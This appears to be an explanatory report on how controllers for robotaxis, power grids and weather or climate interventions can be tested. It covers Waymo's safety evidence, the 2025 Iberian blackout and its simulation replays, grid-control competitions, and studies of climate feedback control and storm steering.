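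A flaw that became known earlier in 2026 shows how specific a useful scenario may have to be. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping. When Waymo presented its learned simulator three months before the recall, it showed a video of a flooded cul-de-sac. A car that handles a flood at the end of a quiet street can still fail on a faster road, where it has less time to decide and more reason to keep moving.

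### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, but the next passenger will ride with the newest one. Suppose that version has driven 10 million miles and is twice as dangerous as the earlier ones, causing about seven extra injury crashes. Those crashes would raise Waymo's total from 185 to about 192 and lower its overall reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 81%. So many of the miles were driven by older versions that the overall figure changes slowly when a new version is worse.

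Using only the newest version's miles avoids this problem but leaves much less evidence. Over 10 million miles, Waymo's average rate would produce about seven injury crashes. The actual count could easily be three or twelve by chance, so a doubled rate might go unnoticed for months. By then, there would probably be another version.

Miles driven before a software update still provide some evidence about the new version if the update changes only a small part of the software. Engineers can also replay past incidents in a simulator to check that the new version handles them. But small changes to a controller can have large effects in a chaotic system, and replays cover only situations that someone chose to save.

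By November 2025, for example, the school district in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

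New cities weaken the evidence in a similar way. All of Waymo's 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025 came from four metropolitan areas, but by November 2026 it was operating in 15. Drivers, road markings, weather and the habits of construction crews differ between cities. Waymo doesn't assume its record will carry over. It planned to begin in Germany by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

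Insurers have long had to set prices for new customers with little history of their own. Their solution, *credibility weighting*, combines the new record with an older one:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{new rate} + (1-Z)\times\text{old rate}.$$

The weight $Z$ starts near 0 and approaches 1 as new evidence accumulates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this approach to robotaxis whose operating conditions change. Suppose a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities, and four in its first 2 million miles in a new one, a rate of 2 per million. If $Z$ is 0.2, the estimate is

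$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.96$$

per million miles. This is a sensible way to set a premium, but the answer depends heavily on $Z$, and therefore on how similar someone thinks the cities are. For a city with a kind of danger that the old ones lack, such as ice, the old record deserves much less weight.

Years of driving on city streets gave Waymo a lot of evidence about junctions and pedestrians, but very little about handling closed freeway lanes at 65 miles per hour.

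### How rules combine the evidence

Regulators are starting to require several kinds of evidence at once, since each has gaps that another can partly fill. The most important attempt to do this is a pair of United Nations rules, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. There are two because countries approve cars in different ways. Under the agreement behind Regulation 185, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

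The UN forum voted for both in June 2026, but Regulation 185 isn't law yet. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in its formal notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it will enter into force immediately, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

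Both rules require virtual, track and road tests, and manufacturers must show that each test environment is suitable for its purpose, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. To show this for a simulator, they must state its limits.

The manufacturer combines this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and must keep monitoring the vehicles once they are in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and this monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

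Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, but a company could tune its software to pass them, and no list of tests could cover everything a car will meet. But somebody has to judge a safety case. An official with a few months and a small staff may have to assess a simulator built by hundreds of a company's engineers, relying on measurements the company chose.

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which the International Organization for Standardization published in November, may help by setting out how to qualify a simulator for testing automated vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the organisation can publish faster than a full standard. The document covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A simulator that models tyres accurately could do well on performance but still fail on use if testers relied on it for icy roads when its makers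 had validated it only for dry ones.

Following the document doesn't remove the need to meet the requirements of Regulation 185. The document may need updating to cover learned simulators. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driverless-car developer that contributed to the document, welcomed it but hoped it would develop to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods".

China has its own national standard, GB 44721-2026. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's corresponding regulation was based on the draft global rule but included additional and more detailed provisions.

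In outline, a company applying these requirements to closed freeway lanes would simulate thousands of closures with different cones, signs, lighting and traffic. It would stage some of them on a track with real cones, including cases that the simulated car had passed, to find out whether the simulator was too easy. Specialists would then supervise the car as it drove past real closures. After release, the company would count every entry into a closed lane, whether or not anyone got hurt, and use the failures to correct the simulator.

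Monitoring would have helped most in Waymo's case, but the published counts are incomplete. Eight entries in five weeks could mean that the cars failed at one closure in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on how many they passed correctly. Without a count of the closures passed correctly, outsiders can't tell whether the June update reduced the failure rate while the fleet drove more, or did nothing. Waymo is in a good position to collect that count. It said it would keep testing with trained specialists after the ban, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), and California won't lift the restriction until the company shows that its corrections work.

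## How can a controller for a power grid be tested?

A new grid controller can't have a full-scale trial in which failure would be harmless, because an operator has only one grid and millions of people depend on it all the time. A car company can try new software in one car on a closed track. The safety case for a grid controller therefore has to rely more on simulation than the case for a car does, and engineers can check the simulators mainly against past accidents and small experiments.

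### Frequency, voltage and line loads

A grid controller has to keep frequency, voltage and the load on each line within limits, and they can fail at very different speeds.

*Frequency* is the number of times per second that the alternating current completes a cycle, which is 50 (50 hertz) in Europe. The large generators on a connected grid all turn in step with it. If customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down. At first the frequency $f$ falls at the rate

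$$\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the missing power and $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, calculates that Spain's machines held about 57,000 megawatt-seconds that day. If Spain had been cut off from its neighbours and had suddenly lost 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly one large power station, the frequency would have started falling by 0.44 hertz per second. It would have reached 49 hertz, where European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically, in a little over two seconds unless other plants made up the difference. A link to the rest of Europe makes the fall much slower, because the whole continent's machines share the loss.

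*Voltage* is a more local problem, and it can get out of control within seconds. It depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment and does no useful work on average. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line supplies a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. A line therefore lowers the voltage when it is heavily loaded and raises it when it is lightly loaded.

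An overloaded line usually takes minutes to fail, as it heats up and sags. But once protective equipment disconnects the line, its power shifts to the remaining lines almost immediately.

### Stability and cascades

A grid in normal operation isn't chaotic. Small disturbances die out, so the largest Lyapunov exponent that matters is negative. Engineers measure how fast a swing dies out by its *damping ratio* $\zeta$. If the swing has frequency $f$, its size shrinks roughly as

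$$e^{-2\pi\zeta f t}.$$

An oscillation in a power grid shrinks if its damping ratio is positive and grows if it is negative. Spanish rules require a ratio of at least 5%, but Rouco puts it at about 1% during two oscillations in the half hour before the 2025 blackout. The slower one had a frequency of 0.2 hertz, so it would have taken about 55 seconds to halve in size, compared with 11 seconds at a ratio of 5%.

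The main danger is a sudden loss of stability, often through a *cascade*, in which each failure causes the next. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, share the supply to a city. If each carries 660 MW and one fails, the other two carry 990 MW each and the city keeps its power. If each carries 700 MW and one fails, the other two have to carry 1,050 MW each. When one of those disconnects, the last line has to carry 2,100 MW and disconnects too.

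A simulator that underestimated the load by 6% could therefore predict a safe outcome when the real grid would black out. The error only has to put the simulated grid on the wrong side of a threshold, and it can do that without growing exponentially. A grid has thousands of thresholds, many of them in equipment that the operator doesn't own.

### Two kinds of grid simulation

The alternating voltage on a line is a wave. Simulations of large grids usually track only the wave's average size and timing, and assume that the three wires of a standard power line carry matching waves. These are called *positive-sequence* or *RMS* simulations. Because the averages change slowly, the simulator can take steps of several milliseconds, which makes it fast enough to study a whole continent's grid.

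An *electromagnetic transient* (EMT) simulation calculates instantaneous voltage and current, often in steps of 50 microseconds or less. At 50 microseconds, it takes 100 steps for every 5-millisecond step of an averaged simulation, and each step has more equations to solve.

The difference matters most for solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines. They connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic devices that produce alternating current under software control. An inverter can react within a fraction of a cycle, and a full cycle lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 hertz. If the voltage jumps 30% too high for 1 millisecond at the top of the wave, the average over that cycle rises by only about 3%. An inverter set to switch off at 20% above the normal peak would disconnect, but an averaged simulation would show only the 3% rise.

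Averaged models can't capture many inverter problems, according to slides by Quint for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large grids. Quint still recommends keeping these models, because EMT simulation is difficult over wide areas, and suggests checking each one against an EMT model of the same plant and explaining any difference. This catches errors that come from averaging, but not errors the two models share, such as a wrong setting copied into both.

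More detail in a simulation also doesn't help if nobody understands what to model. Bialek describes spontaneous oscillations in power grids around the world, which arise when the control loops of inverters interact, as poorly understood.

### Solar plants that behaved unlike their models

NERC has compared models with events many times. Certrec's *Industry Recommendation Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* reports that NERC analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. About two-thirds of this reduction occurred between 2020 and 2024. NERC named poor modelling and poor study practices as contributing causes.

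A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage over a wide area for a fraction of a second, and plants should ride through it. In four of the best-studied disturbances, all in California, many solar plants failed to do so. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* reports that most large solar plants stopped feeding in current when the voltage fell below about 86% to 90% of normal, and about half of those took more than a second to recover. The simulation models hadn't shown this behaviour. Most grid planners told NERC that the models they received from plant owners had errors that made them unusable.

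Some of the errors in the models were basic. One standard check is to simulate a plant with no disturbance and see whether it stays steady. NERC's *Industry Webinar* reports that models often failed such checks, usually because someone had entered the wrong parameters. Some models were in the wrong format for the planners' software.

NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* describes "systemic dynamic model inaccuracies". Plants had passed simulation studies before connecting to the grid, but the models their owners supplied did not accurately reflect how the plants behaved. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* notes that an inverter can disconnect because of how someone configured it, without any physical stress on the equipment. Engineers can't work out such a setting from physics, so they have to read it from the installed device,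 as NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* urges owners to do.

Collecting data from owners has been slow. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) describes an extended deadline for data that owners still didn't have readily available, and a very low response rate. In *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), FERC, the American energy regulator, had already told NERC to write binding standards on data sharing and model validation.

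Most of these errors would be easy to fix, because a plant's settings are numbers in a file. But a controller trained or tested on the uncorrected models would learn to rely on solar plants that stop supplying power when the voltage dips.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The table combines ENTSO-E's slide summary of the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

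| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two oscillations occur. Operators reconnect lines and reduce exports, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
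| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, a 500 MW drop in output removes about 100 megavars of absorption. The voltage then rises and other plants disconnect to protect themselves, which removes their absorption too and raises the voltage further. Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but this reduced the load on the lines, which tended to raise the voltage again.

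Grid operators work to the *N-1* rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one component. According to Digital Substation, all the operators' coordination calculations showed the grid meeting this rule throughout the morning. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, says the panel's report confirms that every analysis showed the system meeting its security criteria. Red Eléctrica also says that the improper disconnections amounted to the loss of at least nine components, far more than the rule covers.

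ENTSO-E's simplified chart of root causes does not list a faulty simulation model. It lists physical and operational causes, such as ineffective voltage control by conventional power stations and equipment that operators had to switch by hand. NERC, by contrast, blames modelling directly. In Spain, the larger problem was the scope of the security checks. A check for single failures can be accurate without testing for nine failures that cause one another.

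### Replaying the blackout

After the blackout, the panel used simulation to test explanations for it. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery alone would not have helped. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". This result is valuable because many commentators had blamed low inertia, and nobody could have tested that explanation on the real grid.

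Interested parties ran their own simulations of the blackout. Red Eléctrica found that there would have been no blackout if conventional power stations had controlled voltage as the rules required. The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned a study from Rouco and colleagues, who calculated how much generation southern Spain could lose before the voltage became uncontrollable.

| Simulated conditions | Margin before collapse |
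|---|---|
| As at 12:30 on the day | 1,268 MW |
| With the power stations scheduled for 30 April | 2,758 MW |
| With the operator's switching between 12:00 and 12:30 reversed | 2,964 MW |

The first figure fits the record well. According to ENTSO-E, the Granada and Badajoz disconnections total 1,082 MW, just inside the margin, and the next group of disconnections brings the total to 2,010 MW. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that one of the panel's leaders put the point of no return at 12:33:18, which was just after that group.

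The replays by Red Eléctrica and the power companies each implicate the other side. Both can be right, since any of several changes could have stopped the cascade. Simulation can show that a change would have been enough, but not who was responsible for making it. Both sides also ran their replays after the outcome was known, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The same is true of the drone simulation fitted to a real flight.

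Missing measurements limited even the panel's investigation. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it couldn't determine why some units disconnected because their owners had no fault recordings. Some clocks were also too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events. Small rooftop solar systems, which operators could barely monitor, disconnected as well. ENTSO-E offers a dynamic model of the continental grid, but it leaves out the local networks these systems connect to. The model is meant for studying frequency and small oscillations, and it would be poorly suited to testing a controller against this kind of cascade. The panel recommended saving a common model of the grid's state immediately after any major event, which would give later simulations a much better starting point.

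### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-known tests of learned grid controllers are the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. At each five-minute step, the controller receives the state of a simulated grid. It can reconnect lines, change the output of power plants, or reroute power by rearranging the connections inside a substation. A line that stays overloaded for several steps disconnects, and the run ends if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

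Rearranging substations is cheap but hard to plan. If a substation has ten connections and each can attach to either of two conductors, there are $2^9 = 512$ arrangements. Two such substations together have 262,144. A person can't compare that many in five minutes, so a neural network that quickly picks out a few promising ones could be very useful.

The 2020 round had more than 300 participants. In one part, an opponent program disconnected lines at unpredictable times on a grid of 36 substations. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won, although its controller still failed to keep the grid running in some of the test weeks. In 2021 the organisers also asked for controllers that could raise an alarm when they predicted trouble, so that a human operator could step in. RL2Grid, a benchmark from 2025, uses the same simulator and adds explicit safety limits. Standard reinforcement learning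 methods still have a lot of room for improvement on this benchmark.

These are fair tests of routing power around overloaded lines, but much weaker tests of grid safety. At each step the simulator calculates only the state in which the grid would settle, leaving out the oscillations and voltage surges on the way there. The whole Iberian collapse, from the first rapid rise in voltage to the loss of the last link, took 84 seconds, which is less than the time between two of the controller's moves. Controllers can also simulate an action before taking it. Their forecasts of demand may be wrong, but they plan with the same equations that determine the result. On a real grid they would have to plan with a model that differs from the grid, perhaps as badly as the models of NERC's solar plants differed from the plants themselves.

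It is hard to know whether any learned controller changes a live transmission grid without an operator's approval, because grid companies publish little about their control rooms. Even after the Iberian blackout, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, noted that the reports it had reviewed didn't document which decision tools Spain's operators had. A learned voltage controller in Jiangsu, China, came close to live use several years ago. Its developers installed a prototype in the provincial control centre, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. The tests they reported used snapshots of the real grid, so the results show that the controller's advice worked in calculations, but not that it ran the grid alone.

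On a power grid, relays routinely disconnect faulty lines and generators adjust their voltage without human input, since no person could react in time. Engineers can usually write down the rule each of these devices follows, but they can't do that for a large neural network.

### Real devices on a simulated grid

Hardware-in-the-loop testing works well for grid equipment. A fast computer simulates the grid and calculates the voltage at the point where an inverter connects. An amplifier produces that voltage, a real inverter responds with a current, and a sensor feeds a measurement of that current back into the simulation. The inverter runs its actual software and settings, so the test can expose the errors that NERC found in models. Engineers can also simulate short circuits that they would not cause on a public grid.

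The connection between the simulation and the device can create problems of its own. Suppose the simulated grid has resistance $R_s$, the device has resistance $R_d$, and the measured current reaches the simulator one step late. An error $e_n$ in the voltage then becomes

$$e_{n+1} = -\frac{R_s}{R_d}\,e_n$$

at the next step. With 2 ohms in the grid and 4 in the device, errors halve at every step. With 5 ohms in the grid, they grow by 25% per step, and the test shows a violent oscillation that the real system wouldn't have. A high grid resistance represents a *weak* grid, one whose voltage changes a lot when the current does. Inverters are most likely to malfunction there, so false alarms are most likely where the test matters most. Engineers can add filters to stop the oscillation, but the filters may also hide a real one.

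A full closed-loop trial is possible on a *microgrid*, a small network, such as a campus or a military base, that can disconnect from the main grid and supply itself. If a new controller blacks it out, few people are affected and a conventional controller can take over. But a campus has no 400-kilovolt lines hundreds of kilometres long, like those whose reactive power helped to push up the voltage in Spain. It also can't reproduce a 0.2-hertz oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe. A microgrid trial is therefore good evidence about the controller's software and its response to real equipment, but weak evidence about failures that occur only in a continental grid.

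### Advice and the N-1 rule

Operators can also let a learned controller recommend actions on the real grid while a person decides whether to take them. This is more informative than running a driving system in a car without letting it steer or brake, because the operator sometimes follows the advice and can observe the result. The record will still make the controller look better than it is, because operators reject the recommendations that seem dangerous.

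Approval also takes time, so it suits decisions about overloaded lines, which allow several minutes. In Spain, 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism, and Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. EPRI adds that automated security checks typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, and that operators had already made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. A person who has to approve a learned controller's proposals that quickly may have no checked simulation to judge them by.

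The N-1 rule can be used to check a learned controller's actions while it runs. Before each action, a program would simulate the loss of each component in turn and block the action if any loss led to an overload or a collapse. On a grid with 10,000 components, that is 10,000 calculations, which a large computer can manage. Checking every pair would take about 50 million calculations, and checking every combination of nine would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$. The sampling methods that testers use to find rare car crashes could pick out the more likely combinations, but only if the simulator includes the reasons components fail together.

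Albustami and Taha propose following the cascade itself. Their method takes one starting event, predicts the voltage at each protective relay over the next moments, and works out which plants would disconnect. The location matters because relays often measure voltage somewhere other than the main grid, such as on the other side of a transformer. Just before the Granada disconnection, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. On simulated grids with up to 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time it covered. It also looks for a quick adjustment of reactive power that would prevent the cascade.

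These results were checked against more detailed simulations, not a real grid. Where relay data are missing, the method does not declare the plant safe, which is the right choice but could leave much of a real grid unassessed. The method would also need the settings actually installed in the relays. ENTSO-E reports that in Spain many of these settings diverged from the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs.

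## What can be tested before anyone steers the weather or the climate?

There is no public evidence that an AI system controls the weather or the climate anywhere. Companies seed clouds, sometimes from drones, to produce rain or snow, but nobody runs a system to cool the planet. Almost all the evidence about how a controller would perform therefore comes from computer models, some with only three variables.

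Interest in steering the weather and climate is growing nonetheless. Mogg (2026), in *This Startup Is Using Drones To Change The Weather For Solar Farms*, describes a company that wants to use autonomous drones to clear clouds above solar farms and hopes to weaken a hurricane later. The most studied way to cool the planet is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, the release of sulfate particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met to discuss such interventions. Kushnir (2026) points out in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that the world hasn't decided whether to use them.

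### Many forecasts, one planet

Weather forecasters can test their stated probabilities because they make many forecasts and soon find out what happened. If it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance, their forecasts are *calibrated*. They can check an ensemble in a similar way. If the real weather behaves like one more run of a 49-run ensemble, its value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 50, so it should be the highest or lowest 4% of the time. If this happens 15% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow.

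Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they scored, an AI model called FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than a leading physics-based ensemble did. One year of storms was enough to show this improvement, and also that FGN's peak winds were too weak and its ensembles still had calibration errors.

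A climate intervention would be much harder to judge, because nobody can rerun the 2040s without it. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall has a standard deviation of 20%, and an intervention reduces the average by 5%. Even if scientists knew the old average exactly, the drop would clearly exceed chance variation only after about

$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 20}{5}\right)^2 \approx 61 \text{ years}.$$

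A change in global temperature is easier to detect. The average varies by only about 0.1°C from year to year, so a cooling of 0.5°C would show up within a few years. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) uses simulations of 2035 to 2069 to study how soon scientists could detect the effects of five injection strategies. It uses three simulations of each strategy, but scientists would have only one Earth on which to observe a real intervention.

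Scientists would also need a climate model to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. If engineers had designed the controller using the same model, a single error in it could distort both the controller's decisions and the estimate used to check them.

### Adjusting the injections once a year

The best-known climate controller comes from Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, who published it in 2017. It makes no attempt to predict the weather. It tries to keep three yearly temperature measures on target: the global average $T_0$, the difference between the hemispheres $T_1$, and the difference between the equator and the poles $T_2$. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) explains that these come from a standard way of approximating how temperature varies with latitude $\psi$. Apart from constant factors, it is

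$$T(\psi) \approx T_0 + T_1\sin\psi + T_2\,\frac{3\sin^2\psi - 1}{2}.$$

*Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) describes how the controller works in a climate model. The simulated injections release sulfur dioxide about 21.5 kilometres up, at latitudes of 15 and 30 degrees in each hemisphere, and the gas forms sulfate particles. At the end of each simulated year, the controller compares the three measures with their targets and sets the four injection rates for the next year.

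A simplified version with one target shows why this can work even if the designer's model is poor. Let $e_n$ be how much too warm the planet is in year $n$. The designer believes that a million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year cools the planet by $\hat g$ degrees, and has the controller add half the amount that would then remove the error. If the true figure is $g$, the cooling arrives within a year, and greenhouse warming has stopped, then

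$$e_{n+1} = \left(1 - \frac{g}{2\hat g}\right)e_n.$$

If the particles are as effective as the designer expects, the error halves every year. If they are only half as effective, the error shrinks by a quarter every year. The controller overshoots by a growing amount only if the particles are more than four times as effective as expected. The real margin is narrower, because oceans take decades to respond fully and the controller may add more particles before the earlier ones have had their full effect.

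Kravitz and colleagues tested their controller in a detailed climate model that simulated 2020 to 2099 with high greenhouse gas emissions. The controller kept all three measures at their 2020 levels, though in 2099 this took 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide. But the targets left out much of what people need from a climate. Because they were yearly averages, summers became too cool and winters too warm. Evaporation and rainfall also weakened.

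Engineers have long recognised the need to test a controller in more than one model. *Climate modification directed by control theory* (2008) proposed designing a controller on a very simple model and verifying it in complex ones. In 2023 Henry and colleagues compared the same four-latitude strategy in an American climate model, CESM2, and a British one, UKESM1. CESM2 reached its temperature targets, but UKESM1 still had considerable extra warming in the Arctic. Rainfall over tropical land also differed between the two models. The real climate could differ from both, so success in one model is weak evidence that the controller would keep the Arctic on target.

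### A cooling pattern learned by optimisation

The recent work closest to a learned climate controller uses an optimiser instead of a trained neural network. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the ocean by 4°C in a simplified atmospheric model. They then searched for how much to cool each of five ocean bands to return land temperatures to normal.

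Their model can calculate how a small change in each band would affect the result, which makes the search fast. But chaos limits how far ahead these calculations are accurate. The correlation between the calculated effects and those found in repeated simulations was 0.91 over 7 days and only 0.49 over 28. They therefore optimised the cooling for an 8-day period, applied it, moved the simulation forward, and started again.

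The resulting strategy removed 92% of the warming on land over two simulated years. The results depended heavily on the choice of target. When the target was only the right average land temperature, the strategy concentrated the cooling on the equator and dried out the tropics. When the target was the right temperature pattern across the land, rainfall also returned almost to normal, although it was not part of the target.

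Dubey and colleagues then applied the same cooling sequence, without adjusting it, in two other models, LUCIE and NeuralGCM. In both, it restored temperature and rainfall patterns better than cooling all five bands by a uniform 4°C. This is encouraging, but the first model and NeuralGCM use the same method to calculate large-scale air motion, so they may share errors. LUCIE is more independent, and when the team optimised the cooling in LUCIE, the strongest cooling was at different latitudes.

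The cooling in the transfer test also followed a fixed schedule and could not react to the new model, so the test did not cover feedback. Reacting seems to have mattered little even in the original model, where holding each band's cooling at its average did about as well as the changing schedule. The simulation set the ocean's surface temperature directly, whereas a real operator would have to cool it with particles or brighter clouds, and the ocean would respond in ways this model leaves out. The runs in the other models lasted only a year because NeuralGCM becomes unstable after that.

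### Small nudges to the weather

Yearly averages respond to large, sustained forces. To stop a particular storm, someone might instead exploit chaos with a small, well-timed push. In 2022, Miyoshi and Sun proposed a way to study this approach, the *control simulation experiment*.

The experiment uses one run of a model in place of the real weather. A simulated forecaster receives measurements of that run with errors added, estimates the run's state, and runs an ensemble of forecasts. If the forecasts show an unwanted outcome, a controller slightly changes the original run, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, this one uses forecasts to decide when to act.

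Miyoshi and Sun tested steering on Lorenz's three-equation convection model, whose path circles in one region for a while and then switches unpredictably to another. They kept the path in a chosen region with nudges smaller than 3% of the typical measurement error. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a later version of the method that acts whenever at least one forecast in the ensemble switches regions.

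That rule depends on the ensemble being well calibrated. If a dangerous switch has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none of 50 independent forecasts shows it is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If the ensemble is too narrow and each forecast has only a 1% chance of showing the switch, the chance that none does rises to about 61%. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that ensembles made by slightly changing the starting conditions of AI weather models were somewhat too narrow.

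These experiments also assume that the forecaster knows the right equations, because the same model typically supplies both the forecasts and the "real" weather. A nudge chosen with slightly wrong equations could push the weather the wrong way, so the hawkmoth dispute over such errors would matter in practice. The controller must also make exactly the change it calculates, which is easy with three numbers in a computer but much harder with the winds around a typhoon.

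According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), the follow-up studies mostly used toy models such as Lorenz's. Japan's Moonshot research programme funded some of this work, including *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), which used a Lorenz model with more variables.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a more realistic weather model to generate examples of extreme storms for purposes such as emergency planning. They searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Some of the changes they found sent the simulated storm onto a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the American East Coast in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. If small changes can steer a storm towards a coast, they might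 also steer one away, but an operator who tried this could cause a disaster by mistake, and nobody could rerun the real storm to check whether the intervention was to blame.

### AI weather models as test beds

A weather controller would need testing on a very large number of simulated storms. AI weather models are attractive for this because they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones, but they would be suitable only if small disturbances grew in them as they do in the atmosphere.

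In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models. They reduced the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a thousandth of its usual size and measured how fast runs with slightly different starts moved apart. In a detailed physics-based model, the energy in the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this physical growth. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it vanished when the researchers ran them on a different type of processor, so it was numerical noise. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four models designed to produce ensembles also had trouble with the fast early growth of small errors.

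*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces unrealistic error growth in AI weather models to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems, but not how quickly errors in the motions spread. Leaving out that error growth improves the forecasts. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a version that advances one hour at a time has more realistic error growth but gives useful forecasts for only 2 days.

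A model that is useful for forecasting can mislead someone testing a controller. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on only the large, slow variables of a Lorenz model, the network's Lyapunov exponent was about one-eighth of the true value. By the usual formula, its predictability horizon would be about eight times too long, so a controller tested on the network would seem to have far more time to act than it really had.

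Whether an AI model is good enough for testing a nudge therefore depends on the nudge's size. After about two days, errors grew at similar rates in the AI models and the physics-based one, so an AI model might be good enough for nudges about as large as today's uncertainties in the starting conditions. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that fast error growth from small scales takes over once the uncertainty falls below about a tenth of today's level. Nudges as small as those in the control simulation experiments would probably fall in that range, where the AI models are wrong.

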